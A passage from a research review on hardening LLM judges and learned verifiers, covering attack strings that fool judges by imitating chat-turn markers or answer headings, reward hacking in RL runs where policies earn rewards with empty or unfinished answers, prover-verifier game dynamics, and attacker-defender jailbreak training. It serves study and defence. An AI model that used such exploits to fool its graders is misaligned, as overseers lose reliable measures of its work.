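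The same recipe with random sampling seems to have only patched known attacks in one judge but made another broadly robust. Omni-Judge, a mathematics judge built from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, stopped accepting the attacks it had trained on but remained as vulnerable as before to the held-out ones. Qwen3-30B, a general-purpose model, accepted held-out attack strings on almost every problem before training and on five problems in 1,200 afterward.

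Omni-Judge's average combines large changes in opposite directions. Hardening protected the judge against some held-out attacks but made it more vulnerable to others. The share of vulnerable problems fell from 62.3% to 40.3% on grade-school mathematics but rose from 34.0% to 71.7% on questions from a range of other subjects.

The figures for correct answers are less reassuring than they look, because the test answers had the same short form as those in training. A further check was meant to rule out that the hardened Omni-Judge merely recognised attack strings, but it could not do so. The hardened judge accepted only 0.07% of ordinary wrong answers to MATH problems, but the original judge had also rejected nearly all such answers, so a judge that recognised only the strings would have passed too.

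Replacing the whole answer is an extreme form of attack. When Li and colleagues appended the strings to wrong answers instead, the unhardened Qwen3-30B was vulnerable on 23.0% of problems and the unhardened Omni-Judge on 58.1%. They did not report this test for their hardened versions.

The two studies also report conflicting results for Omni-Judge, and the conflict is unexplained. Zhao and colleagues found that it accepted a blank space, one of their ten empty responses, on 49.4% of MATH problems. Li and colleagues report that all ten together fooled it on only 0.01%. The difference may come from the prompt or the method of reading the verdict, and either could affect the result of a held-out test as much as the hardening does.

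### Was the training pool too lopsided?

Li and colleagues attribute Omni-Judge's failure to a training pool dominated by one mechanism. About 44% of its 265 strings imitated the markers that separate turns in a chat. No mechanism made up as much as 30% of the pools for the two Qwen judges. After random sampling, 99% of the attacks that still worked on the mixed-subject questions instead imitated the heading above the reference answer in the prompt. The researchers classified only two of the 265 training strings as this kind.

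With random sampling, those two strings would supply about 13 of the 1,666 training examples that consisted of an attack string alone. With balanced sampling, their class supplied about 185. The share of vulnerable mixed-subject problems then fell to 17.0%, and the average over all four problem sets fell to 10.0%. This supports the researchers' explanation, but it is limited evidence about new kinds of attack. Balanced sampling helped by giving more weight to a mechanism already in the pool, which it could not have done for a mechanism the search had missed.

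They also varied which strings Omni-Judge trained on and how many. In the next table, the training-pool column covers all 265 Llama strings, including any that a given version did not train on.

| Strings used for training | Training pool accepted | Held-out pool accepted | Correct answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, balanced across classes | 0.0% | 1.3% | 83.5% |
| 10, balanced across classes | 0.1% | 4.0% | 100% |
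| 20, balanced as far as possible | 0.0% | 12.5% | 100% |
| 50, balanced as far as possible | 0.7% | 99.9% | 100% |
| 10 that worked on the most problems | 1.3% | 98.2% | 100% |
| The 10 empty responses of Zhao and colleagues | 0.5% | 15.0% | 100% |

Testing on a random split can be very misleading. After training on only the ten most effective strings, the judge rejected nearly all the other 255 in the same pool, so a test on a random sample of that pool would have given a false positive rate of about 1%. On strings from other model families, the rate was 98.2%, more than three times that of the unhardened judge. Training on ten strings spread across the classes instead lowered the rate to 4.0%.

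The lopsided pool does not fully explain the results in the table. Li and colleagues attribute the 99.9% rate with 50 strings to some classes having run out, which left 41 of the strings coming from just two classes. But the two largest classes made up an even greater share of the full pool, 230 of 265 strings, and random sampling from that pool led to a rate of only 32.3%. Each balanced version comes from a single training run, so chance may have played a part. The training examples labelled "yes" may also matter. A judge trained on too narrow a range of attacks could learn to approve any short answer that does not resemble them, which would explain how hardening could leave it worse than before, but nobody has tested this.

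The held-out rate depended heavily on how the classes were chosen. The researchers sorted the strings with simple rules based on visible features, and two language models given only short descriptions of the classes sorted them almost identically. When automatic clustering replaced these rules, the held-out rate rose to 96.8% with clusters based on which problems the strings worked on, and to 99.6% with clusters based on similar wording. Developers would therefore need to know roughly what the mechanisms are to balance them. Searches designed to collect varied attacks might reduce that need.

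Another reason Qwen3-30B generalised well may be that most attacks on it seem to have exploited a single broad weakness. One ordinary word of agreement, given as the whole answer, fooled the unhardened judge on 50% to 87% of problems, depending on the set. When Li and colleagues removed every held-out string with a recognisable marker, heading or verdict word, the rate fell only from 98.3% to 94.5%. For Omni-Judge, the same filter cut it from 30.4% to 1.4%. If Qwen3-30B approved almost any short text that did not contain a wrong answer, examples of any kind could have trained it to stop. Omni-Judge seems to have had several narrower weaknesses, each of which needed its own examples. On this account, protection carries over when the old and new attacks exploit the same weakness, even if they look very different.

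### Newly discovered strings

Li and colleagues later repeated the search on two unhardened models, with the problems in a different order, and found 3,954 strings that the first search had not. Omni-Judge was vulnerable to these on 31.0% of problems after hardening with random sampling and 12.3% after hardening with balanced sampling, similar to its earlier rates. The two Qwen judges, hardened with random sampling, were more vulnerable than on the first held-out pool. Qwen3-30B's rate rose from 0.4% to 10.3%, and Qwen2.5-RLVR's from 0.5% to 8.8%.

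The new pool was more than nine times as large as the one used earlier to test the Qwen judges, so some increase was likely. But if the new strings had been no more effective than the old ones, the larger pool could have raised Qwen3-30B's rate to about 4% at most. The rest of the increase suggests that the second search found more effective strings. Qwen3-30B's near-perfect score on the first pool had overstated its robustness, although it still resisted far more attacks than it had without hardening.

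The researchers also used the hardened judges' own text predictions to search for attacks. None of 807 candidate strings fooled Qwen3-30B, and none of 50 fooled Omni-Judge. The Omni-Judge result means little, because the same kind of search had found almost nothing that worked on it before hardening. 18 of 685 strings fooled Qwen2.5-RLVR, and 15 of those imitated the heading above the reference answer. The researchers did not retrain any judge on the new strings and search again, so the experiments cover only one round of hardening.

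### What happened in training runs

The reinforcement learning experiments used the hardened Qwen3-30B as the judge that assigned rewards. A model with half a billion parameters trained on 500 MATH problems for 500 steps, with ten runs for each version of the judge. Li and colleagues counted a run as collapsed if the judge rewarded at least 200 wrong answers out of 8,000.

| Problems | Judge | Collapsed runs | Wrong answers rewarded per run, mean | Share of rewarded answers that were correct | True accuracy |
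|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Unhardened | 5 of 10 | 655 | 52.5% | 15.4% |
| MATH | Hardened | 0 of 10 | 42 | 87.9% | 19.0% |
| Grade-school mathematics | Unhardened | 3 of 10 | 665 | 78.6% | 6.2% |
| Grade-school mathematics | Hardened | 0 of 10 | 27 | 96.7% | 12.8% |

The models received no attack strings and had to find exploits themselves. Across both sets of problems, 88% of the wrong answers that the unhardened judge rewarded were empty. There were 11,594 of these, compared with 74 under the hardened judge. Li and colleagues say empty answers were outside the range of the training strings. If so, this is the best evidence in their study that hardening can stop an exploit left out of training. It also fits the idea that Qwen3-30B had one broad weakness, since an empty answer and an irrelevant phrase both lack a result to compare with the reference.

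Hardening did not prevent every kind of degeneration. In two of the ten MATH runs with the hardened judge, the model still ended up writing very short answers. The model in these runs was also small. In three training runs with a larger, 7-billion-parameter model, the unhardened judge rewarded 96, 164 and 191 wrong answers, so the model exploited the judge without reaching the threshold for collapse. The researchers did not report any runs of the larger model with the hardened judge.

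These runs provide no evidence about balanced sampling, because Qwen3-30B did equally well in the first held-out test with either method. A comparison using Omni-Judge was inconclusive because the small model never produced the strings that Omni-Judge was prone to accept, and training did not collapse even without hardening.

A pool of attack strings can miss the exploit that matters in training, as it did in a control with another judge, general-verifier. The strings had fooled this judge on less than 4% of problems in every set, yet all five training runs that used the judge collapsed. When a solution broke off before reaching an answer, the judge made up an answer in its own reasoning and approved the solution. The search had looked for short strings that changed a verdict, so it missed this exploit, which relied on unfinished solutions.

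## Do repeated rounds converge or go in circles?

Li and colleagues hardened each judge only once, and a second search still found strings that fooled the hardened judges. Further rounds might eliminate the remaining exploits, turn up new ones indefinitely, or teach the verifier to stop the latest exploit while an old one starts to work again. A small game illustrates how these outcomes differ.

### A game with three error types

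Suppose a prover can hide one of three types of error in a wrong answer: an arithmetic slip (A), a misreading of the problem (B) or an invented theorem (C). The verifier can guard against only one type at a time, and the prover succeeds if it uses another type. This is a zero-sum game, meaning one side's gain is the other's loss.

A best response is a strategy that does at least as well as any other against a given opponent. If the verifier guards only against exploit A, the prover can use exploit B. The verifier's best response is then to guard against B, so the prover switches to C. Once the verifier guards against C, the prover can return to A. If each side plays a best response to only the other's latest strategy, every new prover succeeds, however long the rounds continue.

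The verifier does better by choosing which of the three error types to guard at random, with equal probability. A prover then succeeds two times in three, whatever error it picks. If the prover also picks at random with equal probability, neither side can gain by changing its strategy, so the pair is an equilibrium. A verifier's exploitability is the amount by which the best possible prover beats the equilibrium success rate. It is 1 − 2/3, or 1/3, for a verifier that always guards A, and zero for the random verifier.

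This verifier has zero exploitability but still accepts two-thirds of the wrong answers. In general, if there are n error types and the verifier can guard against g of them at once, it accepts (n − g)/n of the wrong answers at equilibrium. With 100 types and one guard, that is 99%, so training could converge and still leave the verifier almost useless.

If the verifier can learn to catch all three types of error without forgetting earlier ones, the provers' success rate falls to zero after three rounds. If provers can always find another type of error, their success rate may never fall, because each new prover succeeds with an error the verifier was not trained on.

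### How to tell the outcomes apart

Researchers can distinguish these outcomes by saving the prover and verifier from every round and testing every prover against every verifier. With only one guard, the provers' success rates look like this:

| Verifier | Prover 1 (uses B) | Prover 2 (uses C) | Prover 3 (uses A) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (guards A) | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| 2 (guards B) | 0% | 100% | 100% |
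| 3 (guards C) | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 4 (guards A) | 100% | 100% | 0% |

Two results are signs of cycling. Prover 1 fails against verifier 2 but succeeds again against verifier 3, and prover 3 fails against verifier 1 even though prover 3 was trained two rounds later.

If the verifier keeps its defenses against earlier attacks, each prover fails against every verifier trained after it and succeeds against every earlier one. This pattern appears whether attacks are running out or the supply of new ones is endless. The newest prover's success rate against the newest verifier distinguishes the two cases, because it drops to zero once the attacks run out and stays high if new ones keep coming.

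The early part of a long cycle can also look like steady improvement. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, point out that a player who seems simply weaker may belong to a cycle that researchers have seen only in part. Someone who had watched only rock play paper would conclude that paper was the better strategy.

### Training against past opponents

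The oldest remedy for cycling is fictitious play, in which each side responds to the average of all its opponent's past moves. In the game with one guard, the verifier guards the type of error that provers have used most often, and the prover uses the type that the verifier has guarded least often. According to *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018), Brown devised the method in 1949 as a computer algorithm, and Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that the players' average results converge to the equilibrium value in any two-player zero-sum game.

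The guarantee covers the average strategy, not the latest one. Each verifier in the sequence guards a single type, and a prover trained against that verifier alone succeeds every time. To benefit from the theorem, a developer would have to keep all the verifiers and pick one at random for each answer. Balduzzi and colleagues saw the benefit of keeping earlier agents in Colonel Blotto, a game in which players divide coins among several areas and try to win the most areas. The last agent produced by self-play did worse than the populations produced by three other methods, but the population of all the self-play agents slightly outperformed two of them.

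Convergence can also be very slow. The usual measure is the duality gap, which is the best possible prover's success rate against the average verifier, minus the average prover's success rate against the best possible verifier. It is zero at equilibrium. *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play* (Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono, 2026) reviews known results on how fast the gap shrinks, including for the game with one guard, which is equivalent to a standard example with ones on the diagonal of the payoff table and zeros elsewhere. If each player breaks ties by a fixed rule, the gap after t rounds shrinks at least as fast as 1/√t. At that rate, halving it takes about four times as many rounds. With n error types and the worst possible tie-breaking, the gap can shrink as slowly as t^(−1/n), so halving it with ten types would take about 1,000 times as many rounds.

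Convergence can be slow even without ties. Starting from rock-paper-scissors, Abernethy and colleagues built, for every whole number k from 2 upwards, a game in which the gap shrinks as t^(−1/k), although neither player faces a tie after a prescribed first move. The game for k = 8 has 76 moves per player, and cutting its gap to a tenth takes about 100 million times as many rounds. They designed these games to converge slowly, so the result does not predict how verifiers will behave, but it does mean that a proof of eventual convergence offers little assurance to a developer who can run only ten rounds.

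Robinson's theorem does not directly cover checkability training, because that game is not zero-sum. The verifier and the helpful prover both do well when the verifier accepts a correct answer. In 1964, Lloyd Shapley found a small non-zero-sum game in which fictitious play never converges to an equilibrium.

Training can also reach an equilibrium without the verifier learning to check anything. Anil and colleagues analysed a version of their game in which the prover and verifier choose their strategies at the same time. Every complete and sound pair of strategies is an equilibrium, but so is a pair in which the prover's messages carry no evidence and the verifier ignores them. Neither side gains by changing its strategy alone, because the verifier would ignore better evidence and has nothing to learn from the current messages. They found this problem only in the simultaneous version, not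 when the verifier commits first.

### Double oracle and its descendants

The double oracle algorithm keeps a list of strategies for each side and finds the equilibrium of the game restricted to those lists. Each side then adds a best response to the other's equilibrium mixture, chosen from all possible strategies. The process stops when neither side can improve. Suppose both lists in the game with one guard start with A. The prover adds B, the verifier adds a guard for B, the prover adds C, and the verifier adds a guard for C. In the resulting equilibrium, each side uses A, B and C equally often, and no further addition helps.

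If the number of strategies is finite, this process must end, because each pass either adds a new strategy or is the last, but it may take far too long. *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2024) shows this with a game in which two players each name a whole number. The player with the bigger number scores 1 point, or 2 if it is bigger by exactly one. The solution is to name the largest number allowed. But the best response to a player who names 7 is 8, so the algorithm climbs one number at a time. If the numbers have 20 binary digits, the climb from zero takes more than a million passes.

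Strategies in this game never go in circles, because each new one beats all the earlier ones. A table of results would therefore show steady progress, yet there is always another strategy that beats the latest one. A sneaky prover may improve in a similar way if small changes to an old exploit are the easiest way past the current verifier. The first fine-tuned Go adversary did something like this, winning with a slight variant of the original cyclic attack.

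Zhang and Sandholm add that double oracle usually does much better in practice, often needing only tens or hundreds of passes even in very large games. The nine rounds in Go and the handful in checkability training are few by comparison.

Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, extended double oracle to neural networks with a method called policy-space response oracles, or PSRO. For provers and verifiers, it would work as follows:

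1. Start with one prover and one verifier, and measure how often the prover succeeds.
2. Choose a mixture of the existing verifiers, and use reinforcement learning to train a new prover against verifiers drawn from it. Train a new verifier against a mixture of provers in the same way.
3. Test the new models against all the existing ones, add the results to the table, and use the table to choose the next mixtures.

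The training method depends on how the opponents in the mixture are weighted. Putting all the weight on the latest opponent gives the simple exchange of best responses that can go in circles. Equal weights give fictitious play, and equilibrium weights give double oracle. An equilibrium may give some opponents no weight, so a model trained only against that mixture may never learn to handle them. Lanctot and colleagues therefore gave every opponent a small minimum weight.

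Checkability training combines two of these choices. The verifier trains on answers from all past provers, as in fictitious play, while the prover trains only against the latest verifier. In the game with three error types, this prevents cycling if the verifier has the capacity for all three guards, because the old errors stay in its training data. If it has the capacity for only one, training on past provers' answers does not help, because each new prover uses an error type that the current verifier does not guard against.

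### When training misses the best response

The guarantee for double oracle depends on finding a true best response. Reinforcement learning usually finds only a good one, and it can get stuck on a strategy that no small change improves. Suppose training easily leads a prover to errors A and B but almost never to C. Once the verifier catches A and B, the next prover fails. The algorithm then stops, and the table shows no remaining attacks, even though a prover that used C would succeed every time.

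An adversary's success rate gives only a lower bound on exploitability, as Tseng and colleagues note. The Go defenders from rounds 5, 6 and 8 appeared robust until an adversary from a later round beat them. Fictitious play can tolerate approximate responses, as Lanctot and colleagues point out, but missing an entire type of error during training is a large omission.

The verifier can also learn too little from a round. If it is trained on wrong answers with invented theorems (type C), it may learn to reject only the wording of those theorems, and the prover can return to the same type of error with different wording. Patching of this kind can make a game with three types of error, which should end after three rounds, go on for a very long time, because each rewording looks like a new attack.

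### Games that mix skill with cycles

Balduzzi and colleagues proved that every symmetric zero-sum game is the sum of a transitive part and a cyclic part, and most games have both. In the transitive part, each player has a rating, and the result of a match is the difference between the two ratings. In the cyclic part, each player's wins and losses against all possible opponents cancel out. Training against the latest opponent makes steady progress on the transitive part but can go in circles on the cyclic part.

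A prover and a verifier do different jobs, so their game is not symmetric. Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, deal with such games by having each player take both roles. Applied to the game with one guard, this means pairing a prover with a verifier to make a team:

| Team | Prover uses | Verifier guards | Beats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B | A | Team 3 |
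| 2 | C | B | Team 1 |
| 3 | A | C | Team 2 |

The teams' game is exactly rock-paper-scissors. If the verifiers could keep their guards, the team with more guards would always win, making it a game of skill.

Czarnecki and colleagues propose that the games people enjoy playing have the shape of a spinning top. Height represents skill, and the width at each height represents the number of styles that beat one another in cycles. The top is widest at middling skill and narrows towards the best players. A training method that keeps enough past opponents can cover every style at its current level, so any player that beats all of these opponents must be stronger. Past middling skill, the method needs fewer opponents as the players improve.

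To test this, they sampled about 1,000 computer players for each of several games and trained with groups of different sizes. They repeatedly replaced the oldest member of the group with the weakest player that could beat the group on average. Small groups went in circles, but above a critical size, training reached the strongest players in almost every experiment. A group of one was enough in a game of pure skill, while no group was large enough to stop the cycling in a purely cyclic game.

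Studies of other games also found cycles. *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) found the spinning-top shape in records of online chess games and concluded that a group of 50 would cover the styles at any level. *JiangJun* (2023) reported a cycle among successive versions of a program learning Xiangqi, or Chinese chess, so programs that improve through self-play can go in circles in practice.

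The spinning-top picture may be too optimistic about attacks. For most of their games, Czarnecki and colleagues sampled players that search ahead to different depths, few of which would resemble an adversary trained to exploit one opponent. Go has a cycle that ordinary ratings would not show. KataGo beats human amateurs, who beat the original cyclic adversary, which in turn beats the undefended KataGo. If hardened verifiers have similar weaknesses, ranking them by accuracy on ordinary answers would not reveal those weaknesses.

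### What the Go and checkability results suggest

Over the nine rounds in Go, the defenders generally resisted earlier attacks but lost to newer ones, which suggests that the adversaries kept finding new attacks instead of cycling through old ones. The defenders kept training on games from earlier rounds, while the adversaries' training data no longer included any games from one round by the end of the next. The adversaries still usually beat the old defenders, so each new attack probably exploited a weakness that had been there from the start.

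Nine rounds are too few to show that the supply of exploits is endless or to rule out a very long cycle. Czarnecki and colleagues prove that Go contains cycles of at least 2^1000 strategies. In their construction, each player uses half the board to signal its identity in about 1,000 bits, and the players then win or lose according to a list agreed in advance. No sensible player would do this, so the proof is little evidence of where training is likely to go, but it means that nobody can rule out long cycles in Go on principle.

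For checkability training, the evidence on cycling is indirect. Kirchner and colleagues recorded a rising number of steps for newly trained attackers, which counts against simple cycling, since under cycling the search for exploits should stay about equally easy. The rise does not show whether a prover saved from round 1 would succeed again against the verifier from round 4, because the new attackers may have found other exploits that were easier to find than the old ones.

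Their pool of past answers makes a return to old exploits less likely but does not rule it out. The pool stays the same size across rounds, so each earlier prover's share shrinks as new ones join. An old exploit could eventually become too rare for the verifier to learn to reject it. The temporary fall in robustness under the gated reward could indicate cycling, but the drift in style that Kirchner and colleagues suspected would explain it just as well. Testing the saved provers against all the later verifiers would help distinguish these explanations, and would require much less compute than training new attackers.

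### Language models trained as attackers and defenders

Since 2025, several teams have trained language models to attack and defend in the same run. The defender is usually the model under attack, which has to refuse a harmful request or ignore a planted instruction, so it is only loosely comparable to a verifier. But in both kinds of training, the attacker and defender adapt to each other.

The simplest version of repeated rounds resembles an exchange of best responses. *MAGIC* (2026) first trains the attacker on examples of attacks, then alternates between training the defender against a frozen attacker and training the attacker with rewards based on the defender's replies. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025), a single model plays both roles. When only the attacker trained, its attacks on 1,000 different requests narrowed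 to a few patterns, but they stayed varied when the defender trained too.

*GPT-Red* (2026) trains an attacker alongside a varied collection of defenders, then tests attackers and defenders saved at different stages against each other, much like the table of provers and verifiers. Later attackers beat earlier ones against nearly every defender, old or new, while an attacker trained against an unchanging defender did well mainly against that defender. This suggests that the attacker was accumulating skill, because in a simple cycle later attackers would have become worse against some of the old defenders. It is less certain that the defenders also kept improving, because an early attacker could be weaker than a late one against every defender and still do better against the final defender than against one from the middle of training.

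None of these findings comes from a direct test of whether old attacks became effective again. The closest evidence is in *CHASE* (2026), which tracks five fixed attacks, all held out of training, over three rounds. It scores from 0 to 1 how fully the defender complied with harmful requests. The average score fell from about 0.48 before training to 0.272, 0.162 and then 0.115. The attacks therefore became less effective on average with each round, but an individual attack could have recovered, and none of the five came from an earlier round of the same training.

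*CHASE* presents the shrinking gains as a sign that the game was converging. Successive rounds removed 43%, 40% and 29% of the remaining score. But as more attacks got past the defender, their quality collapsed, because the attacker could not both evade the defender and stay faithful to the original harmful request. Later rounds therefore gave the defender poorer examples to learn from. The gains might have shrunk because few good attacks remained, or because this attacker could no longer find them.

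## Can the possible errors be bounded?

Further rounds would not show why the gains in *CHASE* shrank, because each round adds results from only one more attacker. A proof covering every possible attack would remove the doubt, but it would need an exact description of what counts as an attack. Image researchers have such a description, but nobody has found a good equivalent for written solutions.

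### What a fixed limit makes possible

The standard image test limits the change in each colour value to 8 steps out of 255, which is too small to change the correct label. A program can check whether an altered image stays within the limit by comparing it with the original. A network is therefore robust on one photograph exactly when it gives the correct label to every image within the limit.

Adversarial training aims to bound the possible errors through its min-max objective but does not prove that it has succeeded. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, point out that when an adversarially trained network classifies an image correctly, this usually shows only that a particular attack failed. They proved a guarantee for a different method, randomised smoothing.

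The method builds a new classifier from any existing one, f. To classify an image x, it adds random Gaussian noise to every colour value, runs f on the noisy copy, repeats this many times and returns the class that f chose most often. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise, with colour values rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Let p_A be the probability that f chooses the most common class on a noisy copy, and p_B the probability that it chooses the runner-up. The new classifier then gives the same answer for every image whose distance from x is less than

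R = (σ/2) · [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)]

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve, so 0.9 becomes 1.28 and 0.1 becomes −1.28. With noise of 0.5 and class probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the certified radius is 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64.

The proof relies on the overlap between noisy copies of the original image and of the altered one. If an attacker moves the image by 0.3, the probability of the top class stays at or above Φ(1.28 − 0.3/0.5), about 75%, whatever f is, so that class still wins. At a distance of 0.64, the worst case reaches 50%, and the top class is no longer guaranteed to win. Cohen and colleagues also proved that no larger radius can be guaranteed from the probabilities of the top two classes alone.

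Distance here is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so the formula limits the total change. Within a radius of 0.64, an attacker could change one colour value by 163 steps out of 255, or 1,000 values by 5 steps each. The standard test allows all 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 photograph to change by 8 steps each, which gives a distance of 1.74, so this certificate does not cover everything the test allows.

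In 2019, the smoothed classifier was both correct and certified on 49% of ImageNet images at a radius of 0.5, but on only 12% at a radius of 3. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes later work that extended the method to regions of other shapes and proved limits on what it can achieve. Within the certified radius, however, the attacker's skill and computing power make no difference. The only remaining uncertainty comes from estimating the probabilities by sampling, and more samples reduce it.

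### Why written solutions have no such limit

Smoothing guarantees that nearby images get the same label, which is useful because nearby images usually should have the same label. Written solutions can be nearly identical and still need different verdicts. In the library problem from Kim and Lee's study, the right total is 168 books, and changing one digit to make it 158 makes the solution wrong. Rewriting the whole solution in algebra or in French changes nearly every word but can leave it right. A verifier that provably gave the same verdict to any two solutions one character apart would have to be wrong about either 168 or 158.

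Errors are hard to bound even in programs that compare only final answers. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of four configurations of widely used mathematics checkers, which accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of rewritten answers that were mathematically identical to the reference. The audit also found a checker that accepted answers off by one whenever the reference was 10,000 or more, as would happen if its tolerance were proportional to the size of the answer.

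Listing the possible errors does not work either. The game in the previous section had three known error types, but an argument can go wrong by misreading any phrase, misusing any theorem or dividing by any expression that equals zero. A category broad enough to include every error, such as "a step that does not follow", only restates the verifier's task. The number of texts below a given length is finite but too large to list, with about 10^470 texts of 100 tokens for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens.

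### Attackers who are not confined to small changes

However, real attackers rarely have to respect the limit on images. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) sorts attackers by what they are free to submit. The last column below extends this scheme to verifiers.

| What the attacker may submit | Example from Gilmer and colleagues | Equivalent for a verifier |
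|---|---|---|
| A given input with changes nobody can notice | They found no convincing one | A given wrong solution with invisible edits |
| A given input with any changes that preserve its content | A pirated boxing match, cropped to avoid detection | A given wrong argument, reworded |
| Any input that looks genuine to a person | An innocent-sounding advert that controls a voice assistant | Any wrong solution that looks like an honest attempt |
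| Any input that carries a required content | Spam that must still deliver its advertisement | Any text that argues for a particular wrong answer |
| Any input at all | A fake face shown to a stolen phone | Any text at all, including a blank |

More than fifty papers on image defences had assumed limits close to those in the first row. Gilmer and colleagues argued that these limits seldom matched a real threat. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over, which is easier than computing a subtle pattern of stickers. The limits also measure visible change poorly, since shifting a picture sideways by one pixel is barely noticeable but changes many colour values greatly.

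Most of the attacks on verifiers belong near the bottom of the table. Sneaky provers in checkability training could write any wrong solution, and the attack strings of Li and colleagues replaced the whole answer.

*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposed a contest in which attackers could submit any image, however much they had changed it. Defenders would submit a model that labels each image "bird" or "bicycle", or abstains, and attackers would get its code and weights. If every human judge agreed that an image plainly showed one of the two and the model confidently chose the other, that single mistake would break the defence. Models would also have to classify at least 80% of a set of ordinary images correctly, so that they couldn't abstain on everything. The main prize would go to the first defence that survived for 90 days.

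The organisers planned a warm-up with three fixed attacks and expected many entries to withstand those attacks but not others. A 2021 competition, *Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet*, later invited attackers to make large, visible changes to a wider range of pictures.

Brown and colleagues proposed a contest that replaced the fixed limit with human judgement. This suits birds and bicycles because anyone can tell them apart. A similar contest for verifiers would need people who could reliably label any proof an attacker submitted. If people could do that quickly, developers would have less need for a verifier.

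### Can any number of rounds certify a verifier?

These difficulties suggest a general argument against relying on adversarial training. A certificate has to cover every wrong answer that a prover could submit, but each round tests only a finite number of them. To extend the results to untested answers, a developer needs a premise that connects them to the tested ones, such as the overlap between noisy images in randomised smoothing. Without one, no number of rounds can certify a verifier, because a sound verifier and one that accepts a single untested wrong answer could produce identical records.

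The argument is correct about certificates, but limiting the attacks would not be enough to fix the problem. Mądry and colleagues trained their networks against an exactly defined set of changes and still had no proof that the networks were robust to them. The missing premise has to come from something other than the training record.

Training may still generalise even if the possible errors are unlimited. There are endlessly many false products, such as 5 × 9 = 36, but a verifier that learns to multiply can reject them all. Every wrong proof contains a step that does not follow, so a verifier that learned which steps are valid would not need an example of each mistake. *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) proves that if the set of possible reasoning steps is finite, a learner can in principle obtain a verifier that never accepts faulty reasoning and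 still accepts all the reference solutions on most problems. However, ordinary training of a language model may not find such a verifier, and mathematical prose has no short list of possible steps.

Some kinds of error probably have more in common than others. Empty and irrelevant answers seem to have exploited the same weakness in Qwen3-30B, so training on one kind helped against the other. The misapplied theorems that Juneja and colleagues' reward model missed may have less in common, because each theorem has its own conditions, and learning to check one theorem's conditions may help little with another's.

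Testing on random samples can also provide a weaker guarantee, a limit on the average error over a set of tasks. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) distinguishes this from a limit on false acceptance that holds for every prover strategy. If a verifier rejects all of 3,000 wrong answers drawn at random from one prover, its false positive rate on that prover's wrong answers is below 0.1% with 95% confidence. This limit no longer applies once the prover changes, and a sneaky prover changes with every training step.

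### Substitutes for a limit on changes

Researchers can limit the provers instead of the answers, as Kirchner and colleagues do by using a single model family. This excludes every other attacker, including any later models from the same developer. It may also make results look more general than they are. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that train a model on a verifier's rewards, 44 use a Qwen model.

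A second approach is to limit the attacker's computing power. Cryptographers do this, as Nasr and colleagues explain, by defining security against every attacker within a stated computational limit, including those using methods nobody has invented yet. For a learned verifier, researchers can report only that certain methods failed with a given amount of computation. A better method might succeed with much less, and researchers have no reason to rule this out because learned verifiers don't rest on anything comparable to the mathematical problems behind modern ciphers.

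The third approach is to consider only text that a model would plausibly write. This excludes many strings that an artificial search finds but ordinary training would rarely produce. Gupta and Joshi note that when Li and colleagues appended their strings to wrong answers instead of replacing the whole answer, the strings fooled judges based on Qwen and Gemma on at most 23% of problems. This restriction greatly lowers the estimate of possible errors, but it still includes the well-written wrong proofs that may be hardest to reject.

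Counting only plausible answers does give a finite set, but a very large one. A model's probabilities for all its possible answers to a problem add up to 1, so at most 1/p answers can each have a probability of p or more. But a 200-token solution in which every token had an 80% chance has a probability of only about 4 × 10^−20. A threshold low enough to include it would allow up to about 2 × 10^19 answers per problem. The set also changes during training, as the model learns to write answers that were once improbable.

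### Soundness from the way the check works

Some verifiers are sound no matter what the prover writes. Suppose a model claims that 53 is the largest whole number that divides both 212 and 159. As proof, it supplies two numbers, 1 and −1. The verifier checks that 53 divides 212 and 159, and that 212 × 1 + 159 × (−1) = 53. Any number that divides 212 and 159 also divides that sum, so no common divisor can be larger than 53. If the claim were false, no pair of numbers would pass the check, however long the prover searched.

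Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024), in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, use checks of this kind to train what they call self-proving models. Their definition of soundness covers every prover P, every input x and every wrong output y:

Pr[the verifier accepts y after interacting with P] ≤ s

The soundness error s is zero in the divisor example. In an interactive proof, the verifier may ask random questions, and s is an upper bound on the chance that it accepts a false claim. This bound holds even if the prover knows the verifier's code and has unlimited computing power. Such proofs exist for every yes-or-no problem that a computer can solve using memory that grows polynomially with the input size.

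A self-proving model gives an answer and then answers the verifier's questions about it. Amit and colleagues train the model by reinforcement learning on the exchanges that the verifier accepts. The verifier accepts a wrong answer with probability at most s, so a model that convinces it on a share β of inputs must be right on a share of at least β − s. With β at 95% and s at 1%, the model is right at least 94% of the time. That figure is an average over inputs, so the model may fail on some of them. The 1% limit holds for each input separately, so more training cannot produce an exploit that works on more than 1% of attempts.

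The verifier has this guarantee because a person wrote it for a precisely defined task and proved it sound. Hammond and Adam-Day contrast this with their own work, in which the verifier learns. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* adds that classical theory assumes a verifier that carries out every check exactly. A neural network isn't guaranteed to do that, so checkability training can use the prover and verifier roles from interactive proofs without being sound as they are.

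### Does a formal proof prove what was meant?

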